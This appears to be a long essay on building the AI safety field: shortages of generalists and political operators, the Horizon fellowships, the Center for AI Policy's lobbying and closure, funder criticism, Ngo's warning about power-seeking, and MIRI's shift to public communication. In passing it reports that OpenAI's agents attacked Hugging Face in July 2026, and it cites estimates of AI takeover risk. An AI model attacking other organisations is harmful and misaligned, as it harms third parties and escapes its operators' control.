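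Zurek also reports high demand for experienced political operators, which is the most direct evidence that the field wants people it has not been training. The claim rests on unpublished data, so readers can't check how many employers said this or what they meant by "experienced". The term "political operator" is also broad enough to include both a former legislative aide and a campaign manager, who would do different jobs. Zurek acknowledges the weakness and says she is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. She had been involved in AI safety for only four months when she published the review.

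The MATS interviews support Zurek's finding, though the interviewees called for government experience, which is broader than political skill. A retired tax official, for example, has government experience but may never have counted votes for a bill. The two sources may also not be independent, because much of Zurek's evidence comes from MATS and a few grantmakers.

### The shortage of generalists

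AI safety organisations also have trouble finding generalists, the people who run operations, programmes or whole organisations. Zurek counts operations among the hardest jobs to fill. She says organisations can hire finance and legal staff from any sector, but jobs such as programme management usually require some knowledge of AI safety. Heads of operations are especially scarce, and without one an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers.

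A shortage of generalists matters for coordination because someone has to run the meetings and institutions that an agreement needs. The Safe AI Forum had to bring Chinese and Western scientists together in several countries, and the UK institute needed officials who could get its pay and hiring rules changed. Organising a research fellowship is useful practice for bringing scientists together, but less useful for changing government rules, which takes knowledge of a particular government.

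Selecting people for research ability makes the shortage worse. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship that takes the 50 best researchers, and that research ability and political ability are unrelated. On average, 2.5 of the 50 applicants with the most political ability will get in. The other 47 or so may conclude that the field has no place for them. If the two abilities tend to go together, the fellowship will admit more of these applicants, but it will still reject people who are very good at politics and only fairly good at research.

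Experienced hiring managers reply that they can teach a technical person to manage people, but can't easily teach a manager enough mathematics to judge a research plan. This is a strong argument for people who run research teams, but it applies less to negotiators, who can rely on technical advisers, as the American diplomats did at the later test-ban talks. Negotiators need enough technical knowledge to recognise when an adviser's answer changes the terms of the deal.

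In summer 2026 two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, ran the Generator Residency, the first programme of its scale designed for generalists. It brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. They worked on projects such as a shared directory of candidates and support for university groups, and some served as chiefs of staff at new organisations. Two of them, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

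It is too early to judge the results, because the organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within a year of the programme's end in August. Even if all 27 residents find jobs, they will be few compared with 2,000 researchers. The residency is also aimed mainly at people early in their careers. It could produce good organisers fairly soon, but a senior negotiator needs a record of past deals, which a three-month programme can't provide.

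### Are there enough applicants?

The evidence suggests that a shortage of applicants is not why posts stay empty. Kairos says that it and other organisations have seen sharp increases in applications to their programmes. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further.

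Other employers say that hundreds of applications can yield five or fewer suitable people, and sometimes none. Both reports can be true if employers count different things as suitable. Suppose 600 people apply for a job, 60 of them have the right skills and 30 are already familiar with AI safety. If the two are unrelated, an employer who demands both can choose from only three people, while one who is willing to teach new staff about AI safety can choose from 60.

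Whether the second employer is right depends on how long the teaching takes. Some hiring managers think a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks. Others doubt this is possible without close mentoring, and mentors are scarce too. The answer probably differs by job. Someone who advises donors on which safety groups to fund must know those groups well, while a lawyer drafting rules for an incident channel has to understand incidents and law but does not need to know the community in detail.

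Employers care even more about whether a candidate shares their aims, which the example leaves out. Zurek describes a choice between young people who do and senior people who don't. It makes sense to worry about this when hiring a head of operations, who will make many decisions that nobody checks. Shared aims matter less in a mediator and could even be a disadvantage. David Sacks had already objected to METR as an evaluator because of its ties to Anthropic, and Meta or a Chinese ministry might trust a mediator more if she had no history in AI safety.

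### Obstacles for experienced professionals

The AI safety field would have to recruit negotiators and political operators who have already been trained elsewhere, most likely people in mid-career. Kairos thinks the most promising people in its programmes can now start doing useful work within five to nine months. That may be enough time for a young researcher, but it is too short for anyone to become a trade lawyer or an ambassador.

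*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals about trying to enter the field. They had 15 years of experience on average, in areas including policy, law, government and communications. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said the effort had stopped feeling sustainable at some point. Several knew people who could not afford a long period of unpaid or poorly paid work.

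Some of the difficulty came from how employers judged candidates. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting qualifications from outside. In a comment on the article, a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If many employers think this way, they will reject diplomats and civil servants, who are among the people most needed for coordination.

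The interviewers were trying to move into the field, and most of the 18 interviewees contacted them after an earlier article about hiring problems. People who had entered easily were less likely to respond, so the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. Employers also gave good reasons for caution in hiring. Some candidates had used AI to write résumés that they could not explain in a call, and others with impressive records did poorly on a sample of the work.

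Some people from outside the field do get jobs in AI safety. Joping Chai runs people and operations at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and previously worked for a consulting firm's technology arm, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. The same event page says that hiring depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. A former ambassador is unlikely to know the people in Berkeley who could provide a referral.

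Employers could easily remove some of these barriers by using ordinary job titles, shortening the first application and telling finalists why they were rejected. A bigger change would be to approach particular people, as governments do when they need an envoy and as Rishi Sunak did with Jonathan Black.

Recruiters cannot remove every obstacle. Governance jobs often require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, as Zurek notes. A retired diplomat would also need a mandate from a company or government to negotiate on its behalf. Without one, she could organise unofficial talks or advise people who have a mandate, but she might find either option less attractive than her other offers.

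### A shortage of political will

Some advocates think the field is focused on the wrong problem because the main shortage is political will, meaning decision-makers' willingness to act on severe AI risks. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says a list now exists of about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, and none of them seems very hard. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to apply. Early on, the community saw the problem as almost entirely technical.

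Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the chance at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort, and about 19% under Plan A. These are one forecaster's guesses, and he earlier estimated a much larger reduction. If they are roughly right, winning political support could cut the risk by more than half.

Many officials appear not to have considered the risk yet. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Of the 1,534 submissions that organisations sent to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, about 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Even groups that worry about such outcomes sometimes don't mention them. About ten organisations, most of which had signed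 a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading.

Political will depends partly on people who work to build it, so a shortage of will can itself result from a shortage of staff. A disaster or a frightening new model could create some will, but someone still has to explain the event and have a proposal ready. Between disasters, officials usually change their minds after hearing the same point several times from people they consider independent. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He had an interest in showing that advocacy needed more money, but the imbalance is consistent with what the fellowships produce.

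The number of people needed may be quite small. Suppose that 500 officials in one country matter most, and that each should have five serious conversations about AI risk a year, for a total of 2,500. An advocate who holds three a week for 46 weeks can manage 138, so about 18 full-time advocates would be enough. In France, perhaps five people do this work, alongside other duties. A country could close that gap by hiring a dozen people who are good at it, which would help much more than adding a hundred fellows who had never met a minister.

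Political will rose quickly in the autumn of 2026, both among the heads of the labs and in the White House, but firm commitments did not soon follow. This is some evidence that will was not the only thing missing.

This delay was partly due to limited political will, since Trump still wanted to win the race. That explains the unfinished incident channel less well, because both presidents had endorsed it. Engineers, lawyers and negotiators still had to work out the details together, and few of the fellowships prepare people to do that.

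## Political work in Washington: the Horizon fellowships and the Center for AI Policy

Few people understand both AI and Congress, and two organisations in Washington tried opposite ways to train more. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know the technology and places them in government offices and think tanks, where they learn politics on the job. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) hired people who had worked around Congress for years and taught them about AI risk. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. CAIP opened in 2023 and closed two years later for lack of money.

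### How Horizon selects, trains and places fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, has a doctorate in political science. He noticed the shortage while hiring for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which he had helped launch. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that hiring technical experts with no policy experience was risky. Hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was often easier, but he thought government was losing good candidates that way.

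Open Philanthropy hosted the first fellowship as a trial, with Zwetsloot in charge, and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate non-profit and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

Applicants for the Horizon fellowship need no policy experience. Successful applicants usually have expertise in a technology, gained through work, research or serious self-study, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Horizon marks application materials without seeing names and pays applicants for their time on work tests, according to a notice by the educator Jude Ogar. Both practices should help outsiders, who often do badly when an employer relies on referrals.

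The 2027 class will train part-time and remotely from January to March, so fellows can keep their jobs. They will study how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of specialists, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In April and May, fellows approach the offices that interest them, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. An office, such as a senator's, can turn a fellow down. Horizon pays for placements of one or two years, and a fellow may spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

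In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. For the 2026 class, the figures were $113,000 and $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to a listing on Grantable. Zwetsloot wants salaries high enough that money doesn't keep people out, but low enough that fellows would later accept government pay.

In a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it was placing another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest class so far. Hosts have included the State Department, the Defense Department and the Senate Commerce Committee. The advertisement gave a placement rate of 100% and said a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service. Grantable puts the share who take full-time jobs in those fields at more than 90%. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives 100%, probably because the undated profile covers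 an earlier period, when fewer fellows had finished. These figures don't show how senior the former fellows have become. Applicants also already want to work in policy, so some would have done so without Horizon.

A fellow on a congressional committee can watch offices trade support for a bill and learn to judge whether it has enough votes to pass. Horizon's training covers memos and how government works but seems to include little on bargaining, so a fellow who spends two years writing papers at a think tank will learn much less about making deals. Zwetsloot says that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent experts.

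Horizon has also started a part-time Career Accelerator for mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months, and for experienced policy staff who want to move into AI, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Unpaid months of job-hunting had driven some experienced candidates away from AI safety, so the Accelerator's grants could matter more to them than the training. Horizon says the biggest obstacle to expanding the fellowship is its own lack of staff.

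### The 2023 criticism of donor-funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Those three each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

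Critics feared that these fellows would shift Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro acknowledged that the arrangement was legal and that companies spend heavily on influence themselves. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

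Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. It refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. On fellows from AI companies, he said he had found some former employees quite critical of those companies.

His reply addresses the suspicion that donors tell fellows what to say. A donor can also influence policy by paying for people who already consider certain risks important, and Horizon's rule on donations does less to prevent that. But the senators' offices chose these fellows, supervised them and could ignore their advice. Lazzaro's summary shows that the fellows had access but gives no example of one changing a bill. Scientific societies have also paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s. The 2023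 case was unusual because one donor supported so many people working on the same subject.

### How the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress

CAIP openly sought a federal law with binding safety rules for the most advanced AI. It operated under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which allows a non-profit to campaign for particular laws and candidates. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023.

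Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote in May 2025 that the people most likely to have a record of supporting AI safety, such as philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to have the skills needed to work with Congress. He therefore hired some people with that record and some with those skills, and had them teach one another. He had himself been an effective altruist and rationalist for 15 years.

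| Person | Work at CAIP | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Green-Lowe | Executive director | Product safety litigator, compliance adviser and data scientist |
| Brian Waldrip | Government relations | Legislative director for a Republican congressman |
| Kate Forscey | Government relations | Technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman |
| Mark Reddish | Government relations | Counsel at a trade association for emergency services |
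| Marc Ross | Communications | Adviser to John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign |
| Ivan Torres | Organising volunteers | Community organiser |
| Claudia Wilson | Policy | Consultant who had also worked for the OECD |
| Joe Kwon | Policy | Computer science researcher |

CAIP drafted its own bill, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to undergo private audits and let a small new federal office block a release if an audit did not satisfy it. It also included liability rules, emergency powers, security requirements for the largest data centres and reports on bulk sales of AI chips. Green-Lowe wanted the government to know who owned the chips in case it ever decided on a pause, though he did not ask for one. In April 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress, CAIP published a version that relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy.

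Staff at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) learned which ideas Congress would discuss. Whenever they suggested banning or pausing superintelligence research, congressional aides gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting. When they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back, often to see someone more senior. Aides also kept asking what other groups thought of a proposal, because most offices only want to support a bill that has a good chance of passing. CAIP therefore kept in touch with technology companies, open-source developers, AI ethics campaigners and the recording industry. An international negotiator needs the same kind of information to estimate which agreements would win enough support at home.

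By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe also wrote that it met most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in 23 months is about 210 a year, enough to see roughly 50 people each quarter, which is too few to cover most of the 535 members' offices. He may have meant the offices and committees most involved with AI.

Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as one giving a safety office more power. None of these bills became law. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because naming them would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. CAIP also publicly supported about a dozen bills and was the only listed supporter of one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In February 2025 it brought 14 university groups to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks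 to congressional staff.

Green-Lowe claimed that CAIP had also changed press coverage. He wrote that reporters used to treat AI safety groups as the project of self-interested billionaires but now presented them as defenders of the public. Some evidence supports a milder claim. When the Trump administration was considering cuts at the US AI Safety Institute, Fortune (2025) quoted Green-Lowe alongside the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a long-established digital rights group, and treated both as ordinary experts.

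Green-Lowe's main defence of the work was that Congress often acts suddenly after a shock. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new banking rules. He thought Congress had briefly been ready to act on AI in spring 2023, but the AI safety community had neither a bill nor lobbyists to offer. CAIP was meant to have both ready the next time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about a year after CAIP closed. Other safety groups were still lobbying, so nobody can tell whether CAIP's relationships would have made a difference.

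### Why CAIP ran out of money

Green-Lowe put CAIP's minimum budget at about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for ten people's salaries and health insurance. In 2024 he spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and only about one hour raising the money for that person's salary for the year. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. He sought money unsuccessfully from eight donors or organisations, including Open Philanthropy, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. By May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Jakub Kraus then told newsletter readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was closing.

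A former staff member gives a less flattering account of the closure in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. CAIP hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. The staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Several people familiar with the donors said these problems mattered more than any general opposition to lobbying, so the writer gave them more weight. The writer concedes that nobody knows quite how much CAIP achieved, but met no one who thought it had done more harm than good.

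Green-Lowe objected most to the lack of explanation. Donors told him that they had found better opportunities, that they doubted politics worked, or that others had advised against CAIP. None gave him a specific criticism he could act on. He also suspected that donors had read too much into one founder's loss of interest. Green-Lowe, one of the few people who have run a lobbying group on AI risk, later joined MATS, a research fellowship, where he helps fellows with their research, especially on policy and governance (MATS, *Jason Green-Lowe*).

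### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

Green-Lowe had an obvious stake in what he wrote. His series of seven posts began in May 2025 as an appeal for donations and became a broader argument that the community spends too much on research and too little on advocacy.

He estimates that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. Research doesn't reach Congress unless someone turns it into a bill and takes it there. The field first needed research to establish why unregulated AI was dangerous, but he thinks that work is finished. As evidence, he lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or presented to decision-makers.

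To explain why donors kept paying for research anyway, he looked at the public biographies of staff at five large funders. He counted someone as a political expert only if they had spent several years working in politics or government and had tried to persuade others to adopt a position. Research at a Washington think tank didn't count. He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with minor political experience. He counted the clear expert as one, each borderline case as 0.5 and each person with minor experience as 0.15, for a total of 5 political experts. Using the same method, he counted 19 researchers, or nearly four for each political expert.

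The ratio of researchers to political experts depends heavily on the five borderline cases, some of which were jobs that Longview had not yet filled. If all five were political experts, there would be 16.5 researchers and 7.5 political experts, a ratio of about 2 to 1. If all five were researchers, it would be almost 9 to 1. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but that doesn't prove that the staff's backgrounds caused their decisions, because an organisation that intends to fund research will also hire people who can judge it.

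Funders consult outside advisers, but Green-Lowe believes that many of them are first-time congressional fellows who recently moved to Washington. A fellow who has seen Congress only under divided government may misjudge how it behaves when one party controls everything. The same caution applies to Horizon's fellows, who may know far more about Congress than a grantmaker does but far less than someone as experienced as CAIP's lobbyists.

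Green-Lowe's last complaint was that nobody who worked on AI grants at these funders had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. For five years he had run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties, and applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to 3 for getting clients health insurance. CAIP, by contrast, never learned how many meetings or amended bills a donor expected in return for a grant. He would let funders override a score if they wrote down why.

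With written criteria, CAIP would have known where it stood and might have changed course or closed sooner. But such criteria suit lobbying less well than housing. A funder that counted meetings would reward a group for holding more of them, even if one conversation with the right committee lawyer did as much good as fifty others. CAIP's former staff member thinks grant decisions already favour groups with immediate, concrete results, at the expense of advocacy. A score sheet could make this worse unless experienced lobbyists wrote it.

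### Replies from funders and commenters

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to the funders before he published them. Several people corrected factual errors, but no one gave him an explanation that satisfied him. One grant manager pointed out that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff he wanted the funders to hire.

In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former CAIP staff member reports two concerns from funders. The first is that a weak group takes up time officials would otherwise give to a better one. The writer doubts this, because Representative Bill Foster attended CAIP's demonstration day and has since gone to other AI safety events. The second is that lobbying can backfire, for instance by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or writing a bad rule into law. The writer takes this more seriously and accepts that lobbying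 groups should meet a higher standard than research groups, though not as high as the one funders have set.

Tax law also discourages large donors, whatever their backgrounds. Americans can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, and many foundations and corporate schemes can't give to such groups. The former staff member estimates that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them. Research groups usually don't face this obstacle, so some of the imbalance would remain even if every grantmaker had worked in Congress.

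The size of that imbalance is uncertain. The writer's best guess is that direct advocacy gets about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million of about $800 million a year. But the writer is 90% confident only that the share is between 1% and 15%, and total funding might be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy could be getting as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million.

Commenters on the two posts offered other explanations. One, who works in government relations, thought that coverage like Politico's had made it riskier for well-known donors to support federal policy work. Others suspected that donors with investments in AI companies, or close ties to investors, avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still funded CAIP. Some commenters who suspected a conflict of interest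 thought donors could be biased by whom they know and trust, and did not question their sincerity.

Open Philanthropy had also recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group with a bigger team and a broader agenda than CAIP's. This suggests Open Philanthropy had chosen a different lobbying group rather than avoiding lobbying altogether. Green-Lowe's argument therefore explains the small share of money for advocacy better than the loss of support for CAIP in particular.

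### Funders' hires and election spending since 2025

Funders have hired a few people like those Green-Lowe wanted. Open Philanthropy recruited a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to support CAIP. That June, Longview Philanthropy invited applications for *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* from people who had worked in government or policy advocacy, even on subjects other than AI. It offered a programme officer $154,000 to $187,000 in pay and pension contributions. But Longview also accepted published research on AI policy as a qualification, so a think-tank researcher could have got the job.

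Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In June 2026 it hired Samantha Wright as a senior programme officer to lead its grants for strategic communications on AI policy. According to her Coefficient Giving biography, *Samantha Wright*, she had funded climate communications and spent over a decade on campaigns in film and social-impact media. She has experience in traditional philanthropy and public campaigns, both of which Green-Lowe had found lacking, but her biography mentions no work in Congress.

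Far more money went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it acts independently of candidates, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national regulation over a patchwork of state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given Public First's advocacy arm $20 million.

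Leading the Future raised about six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic gave. But Anthropic's gift would have paid for CAIP for 12 years, and it equals the former staff member's best guess of a year's spending on all direct AI safety advocacy. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, so an experienced politician now leads two of the main organisations on this side. Anthropic's funding is a drawback for anyone hoping to arrange an agreement between companies, because OpenAI and Meta are unlikely to see a group that Anthropic pays for as neutral.

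### Ngo's warning about seeking power

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favoring people who worry about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo accepted that nobody achieves much without some power, but he thought the community did more of this than most advocacy groups because it feels unusual urgency, judges actions by their consequences, and focuses on elites.

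Outsiders can't see a group's motives, so they judge it by how much power it is gaining and resist through hostile press coverage or an opposing movement. Ngo also expected the struggle to get harder as more people realised how much power AI could bring, because people who are very good at winning such contests would join in. The election spending of 2025 and 2026 fits that prediction. His comparison with other advocacy groups is weaker, because he gives reasons for the difference but doesn't measure it, and trade unions and industry associations also raise money and seek influence over officials.

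His argument explains why Zwetsloot's assurances were unlikely to satisfy critics. Even if Horizon never tells a fellow what to think, a senator's opponents will notice who pays the salary. Horizon could reduce suspicion by drawing on more donors and publishing who pays for each placement. CAIP also wanted influence, but anyone could read its bill and decide whether to oppose it. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal complained that AI safety lobbyists tend to hide their views to gain access to influential people, then find that nobody listens when they finally share them.

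Ngo recommends that the community do more work that outsiders would regard as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also recommends that it care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent enough to respond sensibly in a crisis. For a placement programme, the second recommendation would mean choosing the most capable applicants, including some who think the risks are exaggerated. Donors might find it hard to accept paying people who could argue against the policies they hope for. But an official who started out sceptical but came to support an AI agreement would be more persuasive to other sceptics.

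A later reviewer of Ngo's post thinks legitimacy will not be enough, because American politics divides along party lines over almost any issue that becomes prominent, and AI safety advocates can't change that without electoral reform. The reviewer thinks they have to choose between keeping the subject obscure, which makes laws hard to pass, and making it prominent, which makes it partisan. Horizon and CAIP both had some protection against partisanship. The three senators working with Schumer who had Horizon fellows were a Democrat, Heinrich, and two Republicans, Rounds and Young, and CAIP's lobbyists had worked for members of both parties. An AI treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone, so its supporters would need people both parties trust.

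## The turn to public communication

Horizon and CAIP both focused on a few hundred people in Washington. Until about 2023, most of the AI safety community had a similarly small audience of researchers, executives and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) traces this to a belief that a few very capable people could solve the problem without the public's help or permission. Several groups have since hired writers, broadcasters and organisers to reach the general public.

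### Why the community avoided the public

Many people feared that publicity would start a race to build superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, so a warning can evidently attract people who want to build the dangerous technology themselves. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy or well-connected technologists, whom the community was trying to reach anyway. Most members of the public lack the money and connections to start an AI company.

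Publicity could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran of campaigns on inequality and carbon emissions writes that AI is almost inevitably becoming a left-right issue. The writer sees the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other, as with climate change, and expects progress to be slow at best.

Researchers also worried that campaigns would make their arguments less precise. Those arguments depend on conditions, such as how developers train a system, that are too detailed for a slogan. Another concern was that if campaigners also took up job losses and deepfakes, legislators might act on those and not on the risk of extinction.

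By 2024 some insiders thought this caution had gone too far. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, experts named mistakes such as insularity and relying too much on theoretical arguments. The complaint about theory is weaker now. A reader of Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and groups such as Redwood Research have since demonstrated some of the predicted problems in real models, so communicators have concrete examples to describe.

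In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most voters and lawmakers had never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, but that policy groups wrongly assumed they needed persuading and so guarded their own respectability. Alfour devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a campaign group that tells legislators about that risk directly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Signing a statement commits a legislator to much less than a vote does, but so many signatures would be surprising if the subject were as unmentionable as policy groups had assumed.

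### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted treaty proposals, changed course more sharply than any other group. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky later decided that assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. It spent some years building the rationalist community, then worked on mathematical theory, and in 2017 began a research programme that involved more engineering. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought that programme had largely failed.

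*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave two reasons for putting policy and communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and he had been surprised by how well people outside the field took the argument. In March 2023, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week it was the magazine's most visited page. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday was.

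*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described the aim as an agreement between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

In the announcement, one colleague dissented, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that the field lacked technical evidence that could convince government scientists and decision-makers at the labs. The colleague also expected more from persuading the labs than from regulation over the next one to three years. That forecast has held up fairly well, since the labs' chief executives moved further than Congress did in 2026, but it is less clear that technical papers were the reason.

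Readers of the announcement pointed out that MIRI had recruited people for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that public outreach might require quite different skills.

### Training writers to MIRI's standard

The institute had two people working on communications at the start of 2024 and had hired three more by the end of April. Gretta Duleba, who led the team, wrote in MIRI's communications strategy that the main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with experience in national security. She also wanted to reach the public, because elected officials try to please voters.

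Friends had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, partly because many other groups, including people who privately agreed with MIRI, were already softening their message. She also thought that audiences notice manipulation, and that only the full argument could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide halt.

Duleba found hiring hard because she wanted excellent writers who used only valid arguments and already shared MIRI's views. She thought that if she had to compromise, it would be easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach great writing to someone who already agreed. CAIP's director had reached a similar conclusion about lobbyists.

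Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, had taught high school English for nineteen years and knew how to hold the attention of people who would rather not listen. His account of the work, *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, lists strict rules: staff don't use arguments they know to be weak, don't hide their intentions, and ask for exactly what they think is necessary. When Howe wrote engagingly, the team worried that readers would suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives.

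MIRI's communications team published less than it had hoped in 2024 and missed its launch dates for a new website. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes a disagreement that slowed the work. MIRI's veterans knew how clever sceptics misread an argument, while the new writers knew where ordinary readers get lost, and each group doubted that the other's drafts would work. Duleba concluded this was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team began testing messages and talking at length with readers to settle such questions, but by the end of the year it still had more hypotheses than results.

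MIRI has a rule against haggling. Negotiators open with one demand and settle for another, but Duleba feared that ordinary political compromise would weaken a strong law until it was useless. Her staff are therefore better prepared to put the danger on the agenda than to bargain over what governments do about it. Congressional aides had ended meetings when CAIP mentioned a pause, so a group that asks for nothing less than a halt also needs others who can discuss smaller steps.

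Some sympathetic readers thought MIRI's certainty hurt its credibility. One suggested reporting the range of expert opinion instead, since even a 50% chance of everyone dying should alarm people. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that the institute speaks only for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus.

### The book and its reception

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, and that governments can still prevent this.

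In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that interviews with its authors drew millions of views. It said the book's supporters included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Winning support from people so far apart politically was an achievement for a cause that fears polarisation. MIRI also said that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had told the institute that the book influenced their thinking. It added that it was too early to judge the book's effect.

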